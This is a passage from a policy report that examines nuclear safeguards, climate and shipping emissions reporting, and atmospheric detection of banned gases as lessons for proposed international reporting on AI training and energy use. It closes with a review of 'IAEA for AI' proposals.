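Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but this only gave other governments time to negotiate. A deal with the United States froze the country's plutonium programme in 1994, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea among the agency's priorities.

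### South Africa's operating records

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. The IAEA then had to establish whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium from the weapons programme.

IAEA inspectors had to check whether South Africa had declared all its enriched uranium. Weighing the declared stock couldn't show whether the country had kept more elsewhere, so they used years of operating records from the pilot enrichment plant, which ran between the late 1970s and 1990, to calculate how much it could have produced. They then compared the result with the declared stock, the waste and the recorded losses. An early calculation found an apparent discrepancy, but after more work the agency concluded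 that the plant's likely output was consistent with the declaration.

South Africa made this possible by giving inspectors access to closed facilities and to former staff, who could explain gaps and odd entries in the records. Most of the records came from daily operation, which made them harder to falsify as a set than a summary written for the inspectors. Even so, the agency acknowledged that nobody can prove such an inventory complete beyond doubt. Small errors over a decade of enrichment can add up to a significant quantity.

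### The Additional Protocol

The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which adds to the standard agreement, in May 1997. Each state decides whether to sign such a protocol. The IAEA designed it mainly to find undeclared programmes like Iraq's, so it covers much that contains no nuclear material.

Two of the Additional Protocol's requirements most resemble reporting on AI training methods and chips. The first requires a state to declare research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that does not involve nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls it. A laboratory that tests centrifuge parts without uranium would fall under this rule. The state has to give the location and a general description of the work, but not designs or results. Basic and theoretical research are exempt.

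The rule is weaker for private research, which matters for AI because companies do most of the frontier work. A state must make "every reasonable effort" to report privately funded work, but only work that relates specifically to enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste treatment.

The second requirement covers the manufacture of specialised equipment. States declare where companies make listed items, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and on what scale. They also report exports of specified equipment every quarter, and an importing state must confirm a delivery if the agency asks. The agency can then compare a factory's stated output with known exports and with the plants the state has declared. If a factory made thousands of rotors for a country with no declared enrichment plant, the agency would have reason to ask whether the country had an undeclared one.

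States also describe every building on a nuclear site, their uranium mines, and their plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. Inspectors can ask to enter any place on a declared nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can take environmental samples, which might have exposed the hidden work at Tuwaitha. But the agency isn't allowed to check all this information systematically. It visits a research laboratory or an equipment factory only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and a state that can't provide access may try to answer the question another way.

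In 2004, soon after its protocol entered into force, South Korea disclosed that scientists had secretly used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. The amount was tiny, and the Board didn't refer the case to the Security Council. Still, South Korea reported the experiment while preparing its wider declarations, which suggests that a duty to describe research can uncover work that material accounts miss.

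### Syria

Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. Syria allowed one visit to the site the following June, after it had cleared the rubble and put up a new building. Inspectors found uranium particles, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 agreed to cooperate, but Scoop's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Highlights Iran, Syria And Ukraine As Key Global Tests* (2025) still listed the country among the agency's main challenges in October 2025. Even with an Additional Protocol in force, Syria could have left the reactor out of its declarations, and inspectors would then have needed a tip or a suspicious image to know to look there.

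### Iran after the inspectors left

An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran then applied an Additional Protocol for some years without ratifying it, but stopped in February 2021. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops where Iran made and tested centrifuges. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, the agency therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran now has.

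Inspectors could still measure the uranium, and they were at Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

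The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and past operating records. At 60%, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025. In September it agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but it cancelled that agreement in November. Inspectors still visited many facilities that the bombing had spared, until new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped their work again. During the months covered by the June 2026 report, they had access to only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power plant.

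By November 2026 the agency still couldn't say where the highly enriched uranium was, or how much had survived the bombing. Director General Rafael Grossi reported that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" more than a year earlier. Until then, inspectors had used seals, cameras and repeated measurements to follow the same containers from one visit to the next. If they returned and found 400 of the 440 kg, they would still have to find out whether the other 40 kg lay under rubble or in a hidden plant. The agency aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but its inspectors had been unable to check for 17 months.

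Even the list of facilities had become uncertain. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented them. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The design information would have been especially valuable for this plant because inspectors have no earlier visit to use as a baseline.

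Satellite images only partly replace inspections. They showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. Fakti.bg's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran* quotes Grossi as saying that there was no evidence Iran was building a bomb, but that the agency couldn't confirm that the programme was exclusively peaceful. Both statements can be true, since being unable to verify that a programme is peaceful doesn't prove that material was diverted.

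Iran argues that it cannot safely admit inspectors to bombed facilities or resume normal inspections while the United States threatens more attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the agency's findings as a pretext for military action. The agency replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran's security fears are understandable, but they don't explain why it failed to account for undeclared material before the war.

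In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against, and each can veto any action by the Council. The same kind of referral in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That article dates the original finding of non-compliance to June 2026, but the Board made it in June 2025 and adopted another resolution on access a year later.

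Brundage observes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings on Iran, yet the bombing went ahead. He adds that inspectors can verify large-scale enrichment more easily than a government's decision to build a weapon. The United States and Israel disagreed about that decision, though they accepted much of the same evidence.

### Size and cost

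The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states on 30 June 2025, and Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. That averages about 11 days per location, though a large enrichment or reprocessing plant takes much more time than a hospital with a little uranium shielding.

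The agency's safeguards department has several hundred staff, of whom somewhat fewer than 300 were inspectors in the early 2020s. Safeguards then cost roughly €150 million a year from the regular budget, and governments also made voluntary contributions. Safeguards are the largest programme and took about two fifths of the regular budget, though Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026) complains that they take most of it at the expense of technical assistance.

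The agency can keep costs down because states and operators do the basic accounting. Inspectors test samples instead of measuring every item in the world's nuclear plants, and rely on operators' fear that the next container inspected may expose cheating.

### Unequal duties

Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but all five have voluntarily accepted them for some civilian facilities. The UK accepts safeguards "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" (UK Government, 2018). The United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect.

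These offers were partly a response to complaints about unfair competition. Countries such as West Germany didn't want their companies to bear the cost and intrusion of inspections while American and British rivals avoided them. But the agency inspects only a small part of what the nuclear-weapon states offer, because it has little reason to spend money checking whether a state that is allowed nuclear weapons has diverted material to make them.

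As a result, most of the world's weapon-usable material is outside compulsory safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan have no comprehensive agreements, and North Korea admits no inspectors. The non-nuclear-weapon states accepted the treaty's unequal duties in return for promised access to peaceful technology and a commitment from the nuclear-weapon states, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Many of them say the nuclear-weapon states have broken that commitment. An AI treaty that divided duties the same way would place the weakest ones on the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

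### Did safeguards limit proliferation?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Dozens of countries could probably have built them, and safeguards are only one possible reason that most didn't.

The best evidence that safeguards work is how states have tried to evade them. No state is known to have built a bomb from material under a comprehensive agreement while inspectors had access to it. Iraq and Syria built secret facilities instead, and North Korea expelled its inspectors before reprocessing the fuel rods they had been monitoring. A secret programme costs more, takes longer and gives foreign intelligence agencies more to find, while expelling inspectors warns other governments.

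But several countries with the industrial capacity to build a bomb had other reasons not to. West Germany and Japan had American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes, and could withdraw its military support if they refused. South Africa dismantled its bombs as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, before comprehensive safeguards applied there. Export controls also made equipment harder to buy, and Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

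Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to separate the NPT's effect from the motives of its members. States that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would make the treaty look too effective. After adjusting for this, they still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result is evidence that the treaty as a whole works, but it can't show how much of the effect came from inspections, because the treaty combines safeguards with a public promise, access to technology and pressure from other members.

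The record of detection is also mixed. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration with their own samples, but in Iraq they learned the scale of the programme only after a war, and in Iran an opposition group revealed the Natanz enrichment site. Safeguards probably worked best against the cheapest way to get a bomb, which was to buy a civilian plant and secretly take material from it. They were a much smaller obstacle to a state willing to build a second plant in secret, at least before the Additional Protocol.

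## How climate and shipping emissions reporting work

Climate treaties have no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors, but their reporting duties cover more of the major powers than compulsory nuclear safeguards do. The Paris Agreement requires reports from China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which are all exempt from those safeguards.

### Calculating an inventory

Very little of a national emissions inventory comes from instruments on chimneys. For most sources, government statisticians multiply two numbers:

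emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are quantities of things that cause emissions, such as the tonnes of coal burned or the number of cattle on farms. An emission factor is the amount of gas that each unit releases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, publishes guidelines with default factors for countries that have none of their own.

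Suppose a country burns 10 million tonnes of bituminous coal in a year. Under the IPCC's default values, each tonne of this coal gives 25.8 gigajoules of heat, and each gigajoule releases 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide. That makes 2.44 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal, or 24.4 million tonnes in total. But the heat content of bituminous coal ranges from 19.9 to 30.5 gigajoules per tonne in the guidelines, so the true total could be between 18.8 million and 28.9 million tonnes. Countries should therefore use factors based on their own fuel for their most important sources.

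Governments also check their figures for carbon dioxide from fuel by calculating emissions from supply records. If a country's mines produced 8 million tonnes of coal, traders imported 4 million and exported 1 million, and stockpiles grew by 0.5 million, users should have burned 10.5 million tonnes. If the power stations reported burning 10 million, statisticians have to explain the 5% gap. The method resembles a nuclear material balance, and it does not detect coal that is missing from both the supply records and the users' records.

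Some sources are much harder to estimate than coal. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines assume that 1% of the nitrogen in fertiliser escapes from the soil as nitrous oxide, but give a range of 0.3% to 3%.

A finished inventory consists of a set of common tables and a document explaining the methods, according to *2026 Annex I Party GHG Inventory Submissions* (2026), published by the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). A government can't leave a cell in the tables blank. It enters "NE" if it has not estimated a source, and another code if it has merged a figure with others to protect a company's confidential data. Readers can therefore see the gaps that the government knows about.

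### Duties under the climate convention

The 1992 convention divided countries into two groups. Developed countries submit an annual inventory covering each year from a base year (usually 1990) to two years before the deadline, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. Developing countries have a looser duty to submit a "national communication", a broader report that includes an inventory. UNFCCC's *National Communication submissions from Non-Annex I Parties* gives the timetable as three years after joining for the first and every four years after that.

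Many developing countries fell far behind on their reporting. Equatorial Guinea filed its first communication in 2019, and Qatar filed its second in October 2025. China's first inventory covered 1994 and its second covered 2005, so the convention had no official figures for the decade in between, when China was becoming the world's largest emitter.

### Reports under the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced this division with a single system, the enhanced transparency framework. Each party submits a biennial transparency report with its inventory, its progress towards its climate target, and the financial support it has given or received. Developing countries may use simpler methods where they lack capacity. The least developed countries and small island states can file when they choose.

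The first reports were due on 31 December 2024, and around 90 countries met the deadline, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, counted 105 by late February 2025 and found that all 90 missing reports were from countries outside the convention's developed group. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a proposed decision for the COP31 climate summit that the parties never adopted, gives the total as 140 by 19 November 2026, out of 194 parties.

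The largest emitters mostly filed early. The first hundred or so reports covered about 75% of global emissions, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). The 137 reports filed by October 2026 covered about 85%, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. In May, UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) listed inventories from 38 parties, most of them European, but no full report. Azerbaijan submitted one on 19 November, according to the news agency Report (2026).

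Late filing often results from a shortage of trained staff. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), many developing countries described relying on a handful of trained people, hiring foreign consultants to compile their inventories, and losing expertise when somebody left. Funding usually covers one report at a time, which makes it hard to keep a permanent team. Staffing would be less of a problem for a treaty on AI training, since few countries have a frontier developer to report on.

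### Review by experts from other countries

After a country files its report, a team of experts from other countries reviews it. They read the tables and methods, send the government questions, and recommend corrections. They might ask why the government used the default emission factor for its largest source of coal emissions. Some teams visit the country to meet the officials who compile the inventory. The reviewers are not allowed to judge whether the country's climate target is high enough.

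More than 300 experts took part in the first 50 reviews, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. Experts had completed 112 reviews by November 2026.

This kind of review is good at finding arithmetic errors, missing sources and badly chosen emission factors. It is poor at detecting a false statistic that is consistent with a country's other statistics, because the reviewers, unlike IAEA inspectors, have no measurements of their own.

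Governments then question each other in public. In June 2026, 37 countries, including China, presented their reports in Bonn, and 25 parties sent them 148 questions, an average of four per country, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). About half the questions were about climate policies and targets.

### What happens when a country doesn't report

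A committee of twelve members, who serve as individual experts, handles missing reports. In 2025 it opened 208 cases over missing climate plans and transparency reports, and followed up with letters, reminders and consultations. The committee can't fine a country or suspend its rights, and UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes it as "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

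Most of the cases have closed. C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, counted roughly 59 still pending in August 2026, which fits the committee's July figures of 45 missing plans and 14 parties with missing reports. Of the 119 parties that had no choice about when to file, 105 had submitted everything required. The letters may have helped, but many of these countries would probably have filed anyway. Twelve parties hadn't answered any of the committee's messages, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

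The committee has even less power over inaccurate reports that are submitted on time. It can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" only if the country concerned consents, and in July 2026 its members were still discussing how to define that phrase. By contrast, the IAEA's Board did not need Iran's consent to report it to the Security Council.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, an earlier climate treaty, had penalties. Reviewers could replace a developed country's faulty emissions estimate with a cautious one of their own, and a compliance body could suspend the country's right to trade emission permits. It suspended Greece in April 2008 for failing to maintain a working inventory system. Greece wanted to stay in the permit market, so it repaired the system and regained its rights that November. The penalty did not stop Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, from giving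 notice in December 2011 and leaving the protocol a year later.

### The United States

The United States filed its first transparency report in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. President Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, so the country does not have to file a second report. This was the second American departure from the agreement, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

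The United States remains a party to the 1992 climate convention. Trump ordered withdrawal in January 2026, but leaving takes effect only a year after formal notice, so it can't happen before January 2027. Until then, the country must still submit a yearly emissions inventory. It missed the April 2025 deadline even though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had prepared the document. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained a copy under freedom of information law and published it.

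Outsiders can still estimate American emissions well from energy statistics that the government publishes for other reasons. Nobody publishes comparable statistics on AI training, so a similar withdrawal from an AI reporting treaty would leave other countries with much less information.

### The ship fuel database

Climate reporting gives national totals, which don't show how much energy any one company uses. But the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, receives a figure for the fuel each large ship burns. This is the closest existing case of private operators reporting their energy use to an international body.

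MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires reporting from ships of at least 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume), which produce about 85% of the carbon dioxide from international shipping. Since 2019, their operators have had to collect data on how much of each type of fuel they use and how far they sail, according to *Ship Fuel Consumption Data*, a study by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft.

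The operator first writes a plan for measuring the ship's fuel use, for instance with flow meters or fuel suppliers' delivery notes. It has three months after the year ends to send its totals to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The flag state, or a private company acting for it, checks the totals against the plan and the ship's records. If they pass, it issues a Statement of Compliance, which the ship must carry and officials in foreign ports can ask to see. The flag state then sends the data to the IMO.

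The IMO has no inspectors of its own, so the quality of the checks depends on the flag states. Classification societies, the technical firms that shipowners pay to certify their vessels, do much of the checking. Shipowners can choose their flag, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which together register more than two fifths of the world's tonnage, compete for their business. A flag state therefore has little to gain from being the strictest. Countries that wanted to attract data centres could have the same reason to check AI declarations leniently.

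The IMO has to publish a summary every year. Ships burned 223.4 million tonnes of fuel in 2024, 5.7% more than in 2023, according to Global Maritime Hub's *IMO MEPC 84 maritime fuel regulations*. At the usual factor for heavy fuel oil, 3.114 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of fuel, that would emit about 700 million tonnes. Drewry's *IMO DCS 2024* puts the share of energy from alternative fuels at 8.7%, up from 5.9% in 2019. In the IMO's *Report on annual carbon intensity and efficiency of the fleet* (2025), the secretariat calculates average carbon intensity from the same database.

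The public can't see the figures for individual ships, and even flag states can access only parts of the database, according to CE Delft's *Ship Fuel Consumption Data* (2025). IMO's *DCS User Guidance and FAQs* (2025) describes an anonymised version that users can export. In 2026 member states adopted amendments on access, listed in IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session*, but amendments to MARPOL normally take at least 16 months to enter into force.

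The EU's own reporting system shows that this secrecy is avoidable. The system covers voyages to, from and between European ports, which produced 144.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to the European Commission. Independent verifiers check the reports, and anyone can look up a ship's emissions by its name. Researchers can then compare those emissions with the speed and position the ship broadcasts by radio. European shipping has kept operating under these rules, which weakens the case for the clause that keeps European data centres' figures secret. However, a ship's fuel use reveals less about its owner's plans than a data centre's electricity use does.

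| | IAEA safeguards | Paris Agreement | IMO fuel database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the figures | Plant operators and the state | The state | Ship operators |
| Who checks them | IAEA inspectors | Experts from other countries | The flag state or a company acting for it |
| What the public sees | Mainly general conclusions | The full report | Totals and averages |
| Result of a serious failure | Referral to the UN Security Council | Letters and consultations | No Statement of Compliance for the ship |

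### HFC-23 in the atmosphere

The shared atmosphere makes it easier to check a country's declared greenhouse gas emissions, because scientists can measure the gases at remote stations without permission from the country that released them.

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about as much as 12,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It lasts for more than 200 years, so nearly all of each year's emissions are still in the air the next year. Adding about 12,400 tonnes of the gas (the matching figure is a coincidence) raises its concentration throughout the atmosphere by one part per trillion. Scientists can therefore use the yearly rise in concentration to work out how much the world has released.

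China and India made about 75% of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, and both had introduced programmes to capture and destroy its by-product, HFC-23. Stanley and colleagues calculated in *Increase in Global Emissions of HFC-23 Despite Near-Total Expected Reductions* (2020) that these measures should have cut global HFC-23 emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but air samples showed that emissions rose. In 2018 they reached 15,900 ± 900 tonnes, the highest level on record and the equivalent of nearly 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

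The researchers could not tell whether factories had destroyed less HFC-23 than they reported, which would make the reports incorrect, or someone had been making HCFC-22 without reporting it, which would make them incomplete. Global measurements can't distinguish between these explanations or show which country the emissions came from. Park and colleagues (2023) narrowed down the source with measurements from Gosan, a station on the South Korean island of Jeju that receives air from eastern China. They estimated that HFC-23 emissions from eastern China had risen from 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 tonnes in 2019, in years when China was reporting large reductions.

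### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

CFC-11, once common in refrigerators and insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out its production for almost all uses by 2010, and countries reported near-zero production from 2006 on. The gas still leaks from old foam and equipment, but those emissions should fall every year.

Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous ten years. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north, and the mix of other pollutants in the samples suggested eastern Asia. They concluded that somebody was probably making the gas in secret.

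The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, looked for the producers and reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate that eastern China's CFC-11 emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

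China stepped up inspections and prosecuted illegal producers. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about the average for 2008–2012. The treaty had no international inspectors, but publicity and national police work were enough once scientists had located the source, which took more than five years.

An AI training run puts nothing comparable into the air, and a data centre's heat and electricity use are a much poorer substitute.

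### China's coal statistics

In 2015 China raised its official coal consumption figures for earlier years by as much as 17%. The revision added about 600 million tonnes for 2012 alone, more than two thirds of the coal the United States burned in a year.

China's own economic census of 2013, rather than any foreign instrument, exposed this error by counting many small companies and factories that routine reporting had missed. Guan and colleagues (2012) had already found that China's carbon dioxide emissions for 2010 differed by 1.4 billion tonnes depending on whether they were calculated from national energy statistics or from the sum of provincial ones. The gap showed that at least one set of official figures was wrong, but the researchers could not tell which one.

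The extra coal didn't raise China's emissions by the same percentage, because the emission factors used in the calculation were wrong too. Liu and colleagues (2015) analysed coal from Chinese mines and found emission factors about 40% lower, on average, than the IPCC's defaults. They also estimated that energy consumption in 2000–2012 was 10% higher than the national statistics showed. Combining the two, they put China's 2013 emissions 14% lower than other leading inventories did. Their result is still open to argument because it depends on how well the samples represent all the coal China burned.

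Before 2015, expert reviewers could have followed and approved every step of the method in a Chinese emissions inventory and still accepted a figure that omitted hundreds of millions of tonnes of coal.

### Does compulsory disclosure reduce emissions?

A company that has to publish its emissions may cut them because investors and customers complain, or because its managers see the total for the first time. Two studies tried to measure the effect.

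*The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) studied a 2013 British rule that required listed companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The paper compared changes in these companies' emissions after the rule with changes at similar European companies that it didn't cover. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross profit margins.

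The emissions data came from the EU's carbon market, where factories and power stations must have their figures verified, so the companies could not have produced the 8% by reporting more favourably. The figures were already public. The new rule only required each company to add up its emissions and report the total to its shareholders, and even that seems to have had an effect. However, Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in the same year, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well it separates the effects of the two policies.

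Since 2010, the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required American industrial sites to report their emissions if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The EPA first published the data in January 2012, so managers had already measured their own sites' emissions before they could see those of other sites. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that sites cut their emissions by 7.9% after disclosure. The evidence suggested that managers were comparing their sites with competitors' and that worry about future regulation gave them a reason to cut emissions. Cheap shale gas was also replacing coal in American industry at the time, which makes the size of the effect harder to estimate.

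If the benefit comes mainly from comparison with competitors, confidential reports to a regulator or an anonymised database like the IMO's would lose much of it. The effect is also small compared with the growth of AI. If electricity use grew as fast as it did in Google's data centres in 2024, the growth would cancel an 8% cut in about four months.

The American programme, which has collected reports from about 8,000 sites and fuel suppliers, may not last. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end the reporting duty for nearly all types of site and to suspend it until 2034 for the oil and gas industry. It estimated that this would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. A data centre that runs its own gas turbines can pass the 25,000-tonne threshold with an average output of only about 6 MW. Under the proposal, it would no longer have to report those emissions to the programme.

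## What is meant by an "IAEA for AI"

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" have proposed institutions ranging from an office that writes technical standards to a body that could forbid a training run. Only some of these would receive reports on developers' training methods or energy use.

### What the IAEA does

The IAEA sets standards, receives declarations, inspects nuclear facilities and helps its members use nuclear technology. An AI agency could do any of these without the others.

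A standard might define how to test a model for hacking ability, or how to count the compute in a training run. Reports from different countries are hard to compare without agreed definitions. But a standard doesn't require anyone to report, and most of the IAEA's safety standards are advice that national regulators may adopt.

An agency that receives declarations needs a treaty or national laws that oblige developers to send them. It could limit itself to collecting declarations, as the climate secretariat in Bonn largely does. If it also had inspectors, they would need a right of entry, which governments are much slower to grant.

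Help with technology gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join. The IAEA, for example, helps its members use radiation to treat cancer and breed crops. An AI agency could offer computing time, training for officials or access to models.

Discussions of an IAEA for AI often confuse safeguards with safety. The IAEA's compulsory safeguards inspections look for missing nuclear material, and its experts review a plant's safety only when the government invites them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a University of Cambridge paper posted online in July 2025, instead describes the IAEA as monitoring the safety and security of nuclear power plants. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires governments to report on the safety of their power plants, but the other members only discuss those reports at a meeting.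 An AI agency whose inspectors could check whether a model was safe would therefore have a power that the IAEA lacks.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) gives a longer list of possible functions, including investigating incidents and coordinating emergency responses. The advisory body, a group of experts António Guterres appointed in 2023, did not recommend creating an agency at that point. It suggested that states might reconsider if, for instance, developers seemed likely to build uncontrollable AI or someone deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state.

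### A panel, a laboratory, a certifier or a licensing authority

The advisory body did recommend a scientific panel, modelled on the IPCC, which assesses climate research but doesn't regulate anyone. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the panel's annual report will synthesise existing research. The panel can point out that a developer has kept its training compute secret, but it can't require the developer to disclose it.

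CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the usual model for a joint laboratory. Its members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured sites. The partners would know their own training methods and electricity use without any declaration, but countries outside the partnership would learn nothing new. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage of his plan.

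*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a certifier, an idea drawn partly from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits national aviation regulators, which in turn oversee the airlines. The audits matter because other countries act on them. After an ICAO audit in 2015 found serious faults in Thailand's oversight of its airlines, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating.

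In the AI version, an International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met its standards. Certified countries could refuse to buy goods made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries advanced chips. A developer would report only to its national regulator, and the international organisation would assess how well that regulator did its job. Companies might find this easier to accept because their training records would stay in their own country. But a competent regulator might still enforce the rules less strictly against the country's most important company, and auditors who read only the regulator's procedures could miss that.

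A licensing authority can refuse permission. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would create such an authority. MIRI is a Californian organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before starting them.

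Under MIRI's draft, a developer's report would include the training code and an estimate of the compute. The coalition's technical body could refuse the run if its staff didn't get enough access to the data. Members would also have to move any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, where the technical body could use inspectors, cameras and power measurements.

MIRI chose these limits to stop progress at the frontier, and they are very low by current standards. DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, used more than three times the compute the treaty would allow. Sixteen H100s running at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 would reach the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold in about three weeks. Distillation can take even less compute, and under the treaty DeepSeek could have fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers without filing a report. The draft tries to cover such cases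 by also banning some kinds of research.

### OpenAI, Guterres and the first designs

The current debate began in May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the post *Governance of superintelligence* that attempts to build superhuman AI would eventually need something like the IAEA. The agency would oversee projects above some level of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model.

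They thought that tracking compute and energy use would help a great deal. Theirs is one of the few proposals for an agency that mention energy. They did not name a threshold, and they suggested that companies start voluntarily and national laws follow.

In June 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but only member states could create one, according to TRT World. He didn't specify what anyone would report to it. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also supported the idea.

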